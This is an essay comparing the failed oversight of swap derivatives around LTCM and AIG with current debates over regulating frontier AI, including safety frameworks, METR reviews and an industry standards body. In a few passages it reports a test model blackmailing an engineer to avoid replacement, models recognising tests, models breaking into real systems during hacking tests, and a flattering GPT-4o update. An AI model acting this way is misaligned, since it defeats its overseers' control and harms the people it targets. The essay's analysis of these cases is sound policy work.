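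LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August, which reduced its capital to $2.3 billion. It still had more than $125 billion in assets, or about $54 for every dollar of capital. Its positions were too large to sell quickly, and its counterparties were demanding as much collateral as they could get. By 21 September it was at risk of defaulting within two days.

Most of LTCM's roughly 50 swap counterparties held collateral against what the fund already owed them, but they generally had no extra collateral to cover possible losses between a default and the replacement of their swaps. After a default, all of them would have been trying to replace swaps or sell collateral in the same stressed markets. That would have moved prices further against them and against firms that had never dealt with LTCM.

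The Federal Reserve Bank of New York invited the main creditors to its offices. On 23 September, after an offer from another group of investors fell through, 14 firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund. The New York Fed encouraged them to agree but put in no money.

It is hard to know how bad an LTCM default would have been. LTCM estimated that its 17 biggest counterparties would have lost a total of $3 billion to $5 billion. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) reports that, according to regulators, losses of this size would not have bankrupted any major creditor. Federal Reserve officials were more worried that a fire sale would stop some markets from working for a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* notes that economists disagreed about the nature of systemic risk, and even about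 whether it exists.

### What the regulators had seen

In *The Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management L.P.*, a speech she gave three weeks after the fund's rescue, Born (1998) said that no federal regulator had received reports from LTCM on its OTC derivatives positions. In May she had said she had no fixed view on whether the market needed new rules, but now she thought it clearly needed more transparency.

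She was right about the individual positions, but her own agency had known the total. The regulators had several pieces of the picture, according to GAO:

| Agency | What it had | Why it saw no threat |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC | LTCM's 1997 accounts, showing borrowing at 28 to 1 and over $1 trillion of derivatives | Staff checked more than 1,000 such statements a year for compliance, and had no power to limit a fund's risks |
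| Federal Reserve | A survey of large banks in late 1997 and early 1998, which identified LTCM as a large hedge fund | The banks appeared to have adequate procedures and good collateral |
| SEC | Reports of trouble at LTCM in August 1998, and figures from securities firms | The firms dealt with LTCM through affiliates that the SEC did not supervise |

No agency thought the information it had was important enough to share. Securities firms also voluntarily reported their affiliates' 20 largest exposures, but they subtracted collateral first and usually left out the counterparties' names. LTCM had posted collateral, so it didn't stand out in these reports.

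This suggests that a duty to report would not have been enough. Regulators had one of the most alarming numbers in the case six months before the collapse, but no action followed. GAO thought they might have missed the danger even if they had pooled their information, because they were looking at debts after subtracting collateral. A useful report has to contain the right figures and reach somebody whose job is to act on them.

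### What followed the rescue

Congress first responded on derivatives in October 1998, when it banned new CFTC rules for swaps. In April 1999 the Working Group, which still included Born, recommended that hedge funds publish quarterly reports and that regulators get more information about securities firms' affiliates. It wrote that market discipline had "largely broken down" in LTCM's case, and that people forget even painful lessons over time. Congress never passed the law needed to make all large hedge funds publish such reports.

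The President's Working Group on Financial Markets also listed stronger measures that it was not recommending yet. One was to regulate derivatives dealers that had no federally regulated parent or affiliate, perhaps with capital requirements. The group would consider this "if further evidence emerges" that indirect regulation was failing to limit borrowing. It worried, among other things, that such dealers would move abroad.

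Born (1998) had already answered that worry in *Regulatory Responses to Risks in the OTC Derivatives Market*. She argued that regulators in different countries should agree on similar rules, because otherwise each would be afraid to adopt even modest ones. She was probably right, but international agreements take years, and regulators who wait for one leave the risks unaddressed in the meantime.

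### "No compelling evidence"

In November 1999, just over a year after the LTCM rescue, the Working Group found "no compelling evidence" for regulating private swaps under the Commodity Exchange Act.

This was more reasonable than it sounds. The group had already decided that LTCM's problem was too much borrowing. Swaps had made the borrowing easier, but banks and securities firms had allowed it. About 80% of the positions on the fund's balance sheet were in the government bonds of rich countries. The group also thought of the Commodity Exchange Act as a law against manipulation and the mistreatment of small investors, and nobody had accused LTCM of either. The sentence was a finding about that law alone, so it could be true even if swaps had helped to endanger the financial system, though it is easy to misread as a finding that swaps were safe.

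The President's Working Group on Financial Markets wanted compelling evidence that harm had already happened before it would support regulation, but dealers who wanted legal doubts about swaps removed had to show only that the doubts might harm them. The group wrote that "any reasonable uncertainty can have undesirable effects and should be remedied". There can be good reasons for such a difference, for example if rules are expensive and hard to repeal, but the group didn't give any.

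Evidence of harm was also hard to collect, because most people in the market had no duty to report anything. Companies that lose money on swaps seldom publicize it, and GAO had to compile its own list of losses. A lack of reported problems was therefore weak evidence that the market was safe.

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a market has a serious hidden problem. If dealers must file reports that would reveal nine out of ten such problems, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If only two out of ten problems would ever be discovered, finding nothing lowers it only to about 17%. (These figures are invented and assume no false alarms.) In the second case, officials have learned very little, though they can truthfully say they have no evidence of a problem.

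The evidence needed for a rule should also depend on the burden it imposes. Forcing swaps onto exchanges could destroy useful contracts, so it makes sense to want strong evidence first. Asking a dealer for a list of its contracts is much less burdensome and should require much less evidence. The Working Group seems to have accepted this for securities firms' affiliates, since it wanted more information from them, but it asked for nothing from dealers owned by insurers.

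### Enron and Warren Buffett

Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001 tested the exemption for energy trading a year after it became law. Enron ran an online market in gas and electricity and was itself the buyer or seller in every trade, so its customers depended on its ability to pay. But it collapsed mainly because of false accounting, including partnerships used to hide debts and losses. Other firms took over its trading business, and energy markets kept working.

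In 2002 Congress responded reasonably to the fraud by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law about company accounts and auditors. Senators who also wanted to restore federal oversight of energy derivatives lost votes in 2002 and 2003, and Congress did not narrow the exemption until 2008.

Warren Buffett, who ran the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, gave the best-known warning in early 2003, when he called derivatives "financial weapons of mass destruction" in his annual letter to shareholders. The letter's less famous account of Berkshire's own experience is more useful. Berkshire was trying to close the derivatives business of an insurer it had bought. After ten months, the business still had 14,384 contracts with 672 counterparties.

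Buffett also described the spiral of downgrades and collateral demands that nearly destroyed AIG five years later, though he did not name a company or say when it would happen. Greenspan said in a speech that May that the benefits of derivatives had far exceeded their costs.

### The losses that taxpayers did not pay

Defenders of the exemption could point out that taxpayers had not paid for any of the failures on Wall Street. Procter & Gamble's shareholders bore its loss, Enron's creditors and shareholders bore theirs, and 14 private firms rescued LTCM. Orange County's loss did fall on local governments, but it came mostly from borrowing to buy bonds. Firms also learned from their mistakes, as when banks asked hedge funds for more information and collateral after LTCM. The market had survived such shocks for a decade, which was some evidence that it was sturdy.

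The LTCM rescue is decent evidence about shocks of that size. It worked because the bill was $3.6 billion and the firms that had to pay it were healthy. In September 2008 the New York Fed again asked banks to arrange a private rescue, this time for AIG, and they could not. The first government loan was $85 billion, almost 24 times what LTCM had needed, and many of the banks were short of cash.

Banks also appeared to be forgetting the lessons. In April 1999, the Working Group noted that they had begun to relax the terms they had tightened after the rescue, though the terms were not yet as loose as they had been the previous summer.

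The warnings look clearer in hindsight. None of them identified mortgage securities as the source of the trouble, and anyone who had acted on GAO's 1994 report would have had to defend the cost of their rules for 14 years before the crisis proved them right. That is a good reason not to demand drastic rules after every scare, but it does little to justify refusing to collect information, which could also have shown that the warnings were wrong.

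### California's answer on AI

California has had a similar argument about frontier AI. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have let the state sue them if their models caused a catastrophe.

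Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model for anything risky. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

Newsom did not ask for proof of harm, though his argument sounds like the Working Group's. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill.

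*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts published in June 2025, argued that evidence should include experiments, simulations and the history of other industries as well as harm that has already happened. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. It also discussed tobacco companies, which knew more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public. It recommended more disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. That September, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which includes a duty to report serious safety incidents to the state.

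Others want governments to wait longer. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed SB 1047, argues that lawmakers should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. Past false alarms give this view some support. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A law based on those fears would have restricted a model that now looks harmless.

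But general rules against harmful use do little about a danger that nobody outside the company can see. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that governments should therefore begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models and report incidents. The history of swaps supports their argument, since regulators lacked evidence partly because they had decided not to ask for it.

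### Which AI incidents resemble 1998?

Some of the evidence about AI comes from tests. In 2025, Anthropic reported that one of its models, placed in a fictional company, often resorted to blackmail to stop an engineer from replacing it. This is unlike LTCM, because nobody was in danger and the testers had designed the situation to leave the model few other options. The test shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in ordinary use. Developers have also found that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

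Still, tests give AI regulators an advantage that swap regulators did not have. Nobody could make a copy of LTCM in 1997 and see what a Russian default would do to it. An AI developer can test how a model behaves in a dangerous situation before releasing it, and a government can ask to see the results.

Other evidence comes from real events. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, suffered an intrusion in 2026. Families have also sued AI companies, blaming chatbots for suicides.

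The lawsuits are more like Procter & Gamble's than like the LTCM crisis. They concern terrible harm to particular people, and courts can deal with them one at a time, but they provide little evidence about whether AI could endanger a whole society. The hacking campaign is more like the LTCM crisis, because the danger was real and the public learned of it largely from the company involved. But it did not come close to stopping a whole market or public service. AI has had no clear equivalent of the weekend in September 1998 when officials feared that major markets would stop functioning.

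Waiting for an AI equivalent of LTCM would be a strange policy, since Congress did not regulate swaps even after LTCM nearly failed. The federal government has not always waited. In June 2026 it restricted two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to change another because of what the models might do. It had not said beforehand how much evidence it would need, so developers could not know what would lead it to step in, and outsiders could not judge whether it had acted too early or too late.

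## Could expert firms be trusted to police themselves and each other?

The officials who opposed new rules for swaps thought that traders already supervised one another, and did it better than an agency could. Greenspan (1998), in *The regulation of OTC derivatives*, made this argument to the House banking committee on 24 July 1998, the same day Born asked the committee not to limit her agency's power to act.

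### Greenspan's argument

Greenspan's reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Professional traders look closely at a counterparty before they deal with it. They cap how much it can owe them, and they use netting and collateral to reduce what they would lose if it failed.
2. They want strong dealers, and had insisted on a credit rating of A or higher.
3. If a dealer deceives them, they can sue under ordinary contract law, and dealers know it.
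4. Dealers fear for their reputations even more than they fear lawsuits, because a dealer without a good name can't compete, however rich or clever it is.
5. Traders who know their counterparties therefore do most of the work of regulation, and government "can only act as a backup".

He told the committee that no widespread fall in prices had tested traders' risk management since 1994, and that losses would "mushroom" in the next downturn. He accepted that bank and securities regulators should keep supervising the dealers they already oversaw, but he objected to additional rules for the contracts themselves. That left a gap wherever a dealer had no such regulator, as with AIG's subsidiary.

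The industry agreed with him. That October, the Securities Industry Association (1998), a trade body, told the CFTC that sophisticated parties who negotiate every term themselves have a "vastly diminished" need for protection against fraud.

Parts of the argument held up well. Procter & Gamble got redress by suing Bankers Trust. The bank's reputation never fully recovered, and Deutsche Bank bought the bank in 1999, although losses in Russia had also weakened it. Credit ratings were much less useful. All three big agencies still rated Lehman Brothers in the A range when it filed for bankruptcy.

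### The industry's own rules

Traders also had written standards. *From bombs to boons* (Lockwood, 2020), a study of how American regulators talked about derivatives and risk, describes an influential set issued in 1993 by the Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers, economists and officials. People in the market drew up the standards to answer regulators' worries. They advised dealers to value their contracts at market prices, estimate how they would fare in bad markets, and keep the staff who measured risk independent of the traders. They also advised governments against further regulation, which they thought might discourage new products.

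The advice to dealers was good, and AIG's subsidiary would have benefited from it. But nobody had to follow it, and a firm that is careless about risk is also likely to be careless about voluntary standards.

In 1995 six big securities firms, including Lehman, published a voluntary framework. They had formed the Derivatives Policy Group at the suggestion of Levitt, the SEC's chairman. The framework covered dealings with counterparties, reports to regulators, and risk controls, which outsiders would verify. LTCM did not stand out in these voluntary reports.

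ISDA, the dealers' trade body, wrote the most practical of the private standards, a contract called the Master Agreement that two firms could sign once and then use for all their swaps. Suppose a bank owes a dealer $50 million on one swap, and the dealer owes the bank $45 million on another. If the dealer goes bankrupt, its administrators might demand the full $50 million and leave the bank to queue with other creditors for its $45 million. The Master Agreement combines the two debts into one, so the bank pays only the $5 million difference.

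The bank is much safer as a result. The dealer's other creditors are worse off, since they share $5 million when they might have had a good part of $50 million. They didn't sign the contract and probably never saw it. In her earlier dissertation, *The Construction of Financial Authority*, Lockwood (2017) argues that this was typical, and that the industry's rules mainly served private ends, such as judging counterparties, and largely neglected to protect the public from a financial crisis.

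### How officials came to trust the experts

Officials had once been more wary. In 1992 Gerald Corrigan, who ran the New York Fed, told bankers that he could not see why so many borrowers wanted to swap one kind of interest rate for another. "I hope this sounds like a warning, because it is," he said. That September a trade magazine ran a cover showing the globe with a lit fuse. Some people wanted to ban banks from the derivatives business.

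By 1994 Corrigan was an executive at Goldman Sachs. He told a House subcommittee that the danger had fallen because firms had dramatically improved their controls, and that he was "hard pressed" to think of a sensible law that would help. Lockwood leaves open whether Corrigan changed his mind because of his new job or because of the industry's new practices.

She attributes the wider shift to a change in how officials understood risk. In the early 1990s many of them worried about systemic risk, which comes from the links between firms. Later they tended to describe risk as something inside each firm, which specialists could measure and manage with mathematical models. A loss then looked like one firm's mistake. When the British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after a trader hid his losses, officials blamed the trader and his managers. (He had traded mostly on exchanges, so his losses revealed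 little about swaps.) A 1997 Treasury report found that in most of the well-known losses, managers had failed to control "rogue traders".

Mary Schapiro, then an SEC commissioner, saw a problem with relying on firms to police themselves in 1993. She granted that firms could make prudent decisions about their own business, but said they had no "natural inclination or, more important, responsibility to look at the 'big picture'". Still, she later cooperated with the voluntary framework as chair of the CFTC.

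Lockwood's evidence is what officials said publicly in speeches, testimony and reports from about 1985 to 2007. It shows well how they justified leaving swaps alone, but it can't show that these ideas caused the decision, and she says herself that nobody can know whether the officials believed them. Lobbying would explain much of the outcome without any change in ideas. She also makes GAO's 1994 position sound closer to the industry's than it was. GAO did say that a firm's directors had the main responsibility for managing its risks, but it also urged Congress to put every major dealer under federal regulation.

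Her account does help explain why expertise reassured people so much. In 1992 David Mullins, the vice chairman of the Federal Reserve and later a partner in LTCM, said he was not "especially impressed by the ability of the regulators and Congress" to design rules for new markets. His doubts were reasonable, given the trouble the exchange-trading rule had caused.

### The harm that nobody priced

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a bargain an externality. Suppose a dealer has a 2% chance of failing in any year. Its counterparties hold plenty of collateral, so its failure would cost them only $10 million. It would cost everyone else $500 million, because frightened lenders would stop lending to sound companies, which would then lay off staff. (These figures are invented.)

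The dealer could halve its chance of failing by keeping more cash, at a cost of $1 million a year. That would save its counterparties an average of $100,000 a year, so they won't accept terms bad enough to cover the $1 million. It would save everyone else an average of $5 million a year, but they have no contract with the dealer and nothing to bargain with. The dealer therefore doesn't keep the extra cash, even though everyone in the example has judged their own risk correctly and the $1 million would save an average of $5.1 million a year.

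Collateral can make this worse. The more of it the counterparties hold, the less they care whether the dealer survives. Their demands for more collateral can also help bring the dealer down, as happened at AIG, even though they are behaving just as Greenspan said prudent traders would.

Greenspan had also treated the growth of the market as evidence, arguing that traders' choice to deal outside the regulated exchanges implied they did not think the benefits of the Commodity Exchange Act were worth its costs. That is a fair inference about the rules' value to traders, but traders' choices don't show what the rules were worth to the people who would pay for a crisis.

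On 23 October 2008 Greenspan told a House committee that he had made a mistake in presuming that banks' self-interest made them the best protectors of their own shareholders. He said that he and others who had relied on this were in "a state of shocked disbelief". He conceded that credit default swaps had serious problems, but he still defended most other derivatives.

Greenspan's admission was unusually frank, but it covered only part of the problem. He admitted that firms had failed to protect themselves, which was true of many of them, and LTCM's lenders had been similarly careless a decade earlier. But a bank that protects its own shareholders perfectly can still endanger other people. That danger would have remained even if bankers had been as shrewd as Greenspan once thought, though the crisis might have been smaller.

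### What AI developers have promised

AI developers have also written standards for themselves, called safety frameworks. In its framework, a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will add if a model has those abilities. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but largely lets them decide what goes in it.

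Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can be careful and still succeed, and others have to match it. The spread of the frameworks is decent evidence for the idea. But the developers have also left exceptions in their commitments. In its 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

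Anthropic has loosened its promises as well. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, who works for an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, as complaining that the third version of Anthropic's framework "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed steps, including strict filters on biology, that he said had cost Anthropic a great deal of business.

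It is reasonable to want flexibility when the technology changes this fast, but an AI developer can change its framework without the agreement of anyone outside the company. A dealer could not rewrite its swaps when they became expensive, because the other side had signed them too.

Anthropic did slow down in late 2026. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to guard it better against theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

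Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so it gave up future rather than present income. Still, this is evidence against the view that AI companies will never trade speed for safety.

Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence that outsiders can rely on expert firms to police themselves. The company chose how long to wait and will judge for itself whether its work is good enough to resume, and none of its rivals has to wait. Amodei doesn't seem to think voluntary steps are enough either. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) warned that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and in November he proposed principles for legislation.

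### What only the firms can find out

The best argument for self-policing is that developers know far more about their models than anyone else and can examine them months before the public sees them.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been led to believe they were in a simulation, but an outside firm's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed "a failure of operational security", as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

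Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then disclosed a fourth case, from January. The company had first searched about 141,000 test records but left out some that it should have included. Staff found the missing records while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

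The firm's expertise and access mattered, because an outside agency would have struggled to do that search. But the fourth case came to light because someone outside the firm had asked to see the records. Calvin also points out that Anthropic told Congress in a letter, which it later walked back, that the incidents were best understood as the result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals.

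Anthropic has published other unflattering findings. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's 186-page document. AIG's managers, by contrast, were still reassuring investors in August 2007. Outsiders can use such admissions to help assess a company, though they can't tell how much it has left out.

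### Who is the counterparty?

Greenspan's argument depends on a counterparty who has money at stake, can see the risk and can refuse the deal, and frontier AI has no obvious equivalent.

Customers can stop using a model, and they are good judges of whether it writes decent code. They have much less reason to care whether it helps a stranger attack a hospital, and little chance of finding out in advance. They can also misjudge the product itself. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively. The company later said that some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but it had released the update partly because users in trials liked it.

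An insurer that had to pay for harm to outsiders would come closer to policing an AI developer. It would want to inspect the developer, and it could charge more to cover a dangerous model. But no insurer could cover a true catastrophe, and in 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies.

Employees often see the risk first, but they depend on the company for their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported.

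The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, they said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI holds the evidence. A company needs to protect its secrets, and a safety researcher can mishandle them. But when the company alone decides what its staff may tell an evaluator, even a justified dismissal may make other researchers more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

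In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) gave the evaluator METR's view of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or cut the review, but it cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

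METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models may improve them faster than anyone can make them safe. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

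Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same document, and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

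Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check much of this for themselves. According to its opening notice, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That concern may well be sincere, since a recipe for faster AI research would help careless companies too. METR had at least kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

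These reviews are better than anything the public had on swap dealers in 1998, but an evaluator can do little about a bad result. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. A bank with similar doubts about a swap dealer could have refused to trade with it or demanded collateral, whereas METR could only publish its opinion and wait for the next report.

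In September Amodei promised to go further and give evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside big banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, as METR discloses, and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants. Gyges goes too far in suggesting the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, given what METR published in the next two months. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because bank supervisors have legal powers to see a bank's records and order changes, and the bank can't send them away.

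## Would an industry-funded regulator for AI avoid the earlier mistake?

A self-regulatory organisation is a middle option between government inspectors and companies' own promises. An industry pays for the organisation, which writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The CFTC raised this option for swaps in the last five questions of its 1998 release. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed such a body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

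### How FINRA works

Brokerage firms have to join FINRA before they can trade securities, and their fees pay for it. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, wants a similar body for AI. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), he puts FINRA's membership at more than 3,000 firms and its budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

Suppose a FINRA examiner finds that a brokerage has been steering retired customers into risky funds because those funds pay higher commissions. FINRA can fine the firm, order it to repay the customers, or permanently bar the brokers from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

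FINRA also writes the rules its members must follow, but the SEC has final authority over them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often take a few months. The SEC also requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

The swap dealers' trade body, ISDA, wrote standards too, and its Master Agreement was a good one. But a dealer could trade swaps without joining ISDA, and ISDA had no power to inspect anyone's books or impose fines. No government agency approved its standards or could order it to change them. ISDA could not have made AIG's subsidiary disclose its swaps or keep more cash.

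A better arrangement already existed in the futures industry. Since 1982 it has had its own self-regulator, the National Futures Association, which the CFTC supervises. Swap dealers did not have to join the association until after Congress passed the 2010 law.

### FINRA's record

In the 1930s Congress let stock exchanges and share dealers largely regulate themselves. William Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to a Cato Institute essay on AI regulation, gaps later became apparent in what the self-regulators did, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over them.

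The worst scandal came later. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. Nasdaq prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists reported that dealers in many popular stocks almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20.125, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. If a competing dealer might have charged $20.125, a customer who bought 1,000 shares at $20.25 paid an extra $125.

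In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police its dealers properly. The NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. The SEC also required changes to the NASD's board, including seats reserved for the public.

The case reflects badly on self-regulation, because a body funded by dealers had overlooked dealers overcharging the public. But outsiders spotted the pattern in published prices, and the SEC had the power to punish the regulator itself. The swap market had no public prices, and no one had authority over its trade body.

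Bernard Madoff's case is less reassuring about supervision. His brokerage belonged to the NASD and then to FINRA, and he had once chaired Nasdaq. He ran an enormous fraud until he confessed in December 2008. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite receiving several detailed warnings about him. Mark Thomas argues that it would be harder to hide among a dozen AI developers than among thousands of brokers. He is probably right, but each of a dozen very rich members would also have far more influence over its regulator.

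### Hassabis's framework and the Treasury's plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis suggested a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

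At first, developers would volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

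The weak point is the move from voluntary to compulsory review. Hassabis gave no date for it and did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. The Working Group left a similar gap in 1999, when it said some swap markets might need regulation later but did not say who would regulate them. Congress could close the gap by setting a date in law.

Three days after Hassabis published his framework, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the version of the story in Claims Journal, the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what the SEC would do. The SEC has supervised self-regulators for 90 years, but it has no particular expertise in biological weapons or hacking.

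### What became of the plan

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised Hassabis's recommendations. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

By late September the government's part in the plan had stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a report by The Information that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. The three companies were instead planning a body of their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce those standards.

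On 29 September Trump met the heads of several AI companies at the White House. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord that promised internal controls and independent audits. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Greenspan had said much the same of swap dealers, who at least had money at stake. An AI company might want to expose a rival's carelessness, but it has no right to inspect the rival's laboratory.

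Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. AI companies may already be required to report security incidents. The news-summary site AiSeek (2026), in *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules*, reported that the administration ordered them to do so on 9 October, with unclear penalties for those that don't.

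As of early December 2026, then, the United States has no FINRA for AI, and the Treasury's plan appears to be dormant.

### The stock exchange's filing

A smaller proposal uses existing powers. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small exchange that opened in 2020, has asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards. The standards would require public reporting and a yearly independent examination of companies' policies and safeguards on AI risk, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

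American stock exchanges are self-regulatory organisations under the SEC, so this route needs no new law. If the SEC approves a listing standard, the exchange can enforce it against the companies that list there. But companies choose where to list, and one that dislikes the examination can go to a bigger exchange that doesn't require it. The filing would matter much more if the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq copied it. Even then, it would not apply to a developer that stayed private.

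### Who pays the examiner?

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think a body like FINRA could work if its designers get the details right. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi advised the government's standards institute on AI. In July 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they raised five questions about the design. Hassabis's framework has at least a partial answer to each:

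| Question | The problem | What Hassabis proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would be paying for their own oversight | Independent experts on the board |
| National security | Some test results would be secrets, and foreign spies would want them | Testing with federal agencies and the national laboratories |
| Legitimacy | Allies may distrust an American industry body, and the public also worries about jobs and privacy | An American start that leads to shared international standards |
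| Access and talent | Companies decide what evaluators see, one release at a time, and employ most of the experts | Compulsory review later on, and enough money to hire good people |
| Measurement | Tests go out of date, and a model can change after it passes | New tests roughly every quarter, some of them hidden from developers |

On independence, Nguyen and colleagues compare the proposal to the credit-rating agencies. Before 2008, a bank that put together a CDO paid an agency to rate it. If the bank expected a low rating, it could go to another agency, so a strict agency risked losing customers. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed, including layers of the CDOs that AIG insured.

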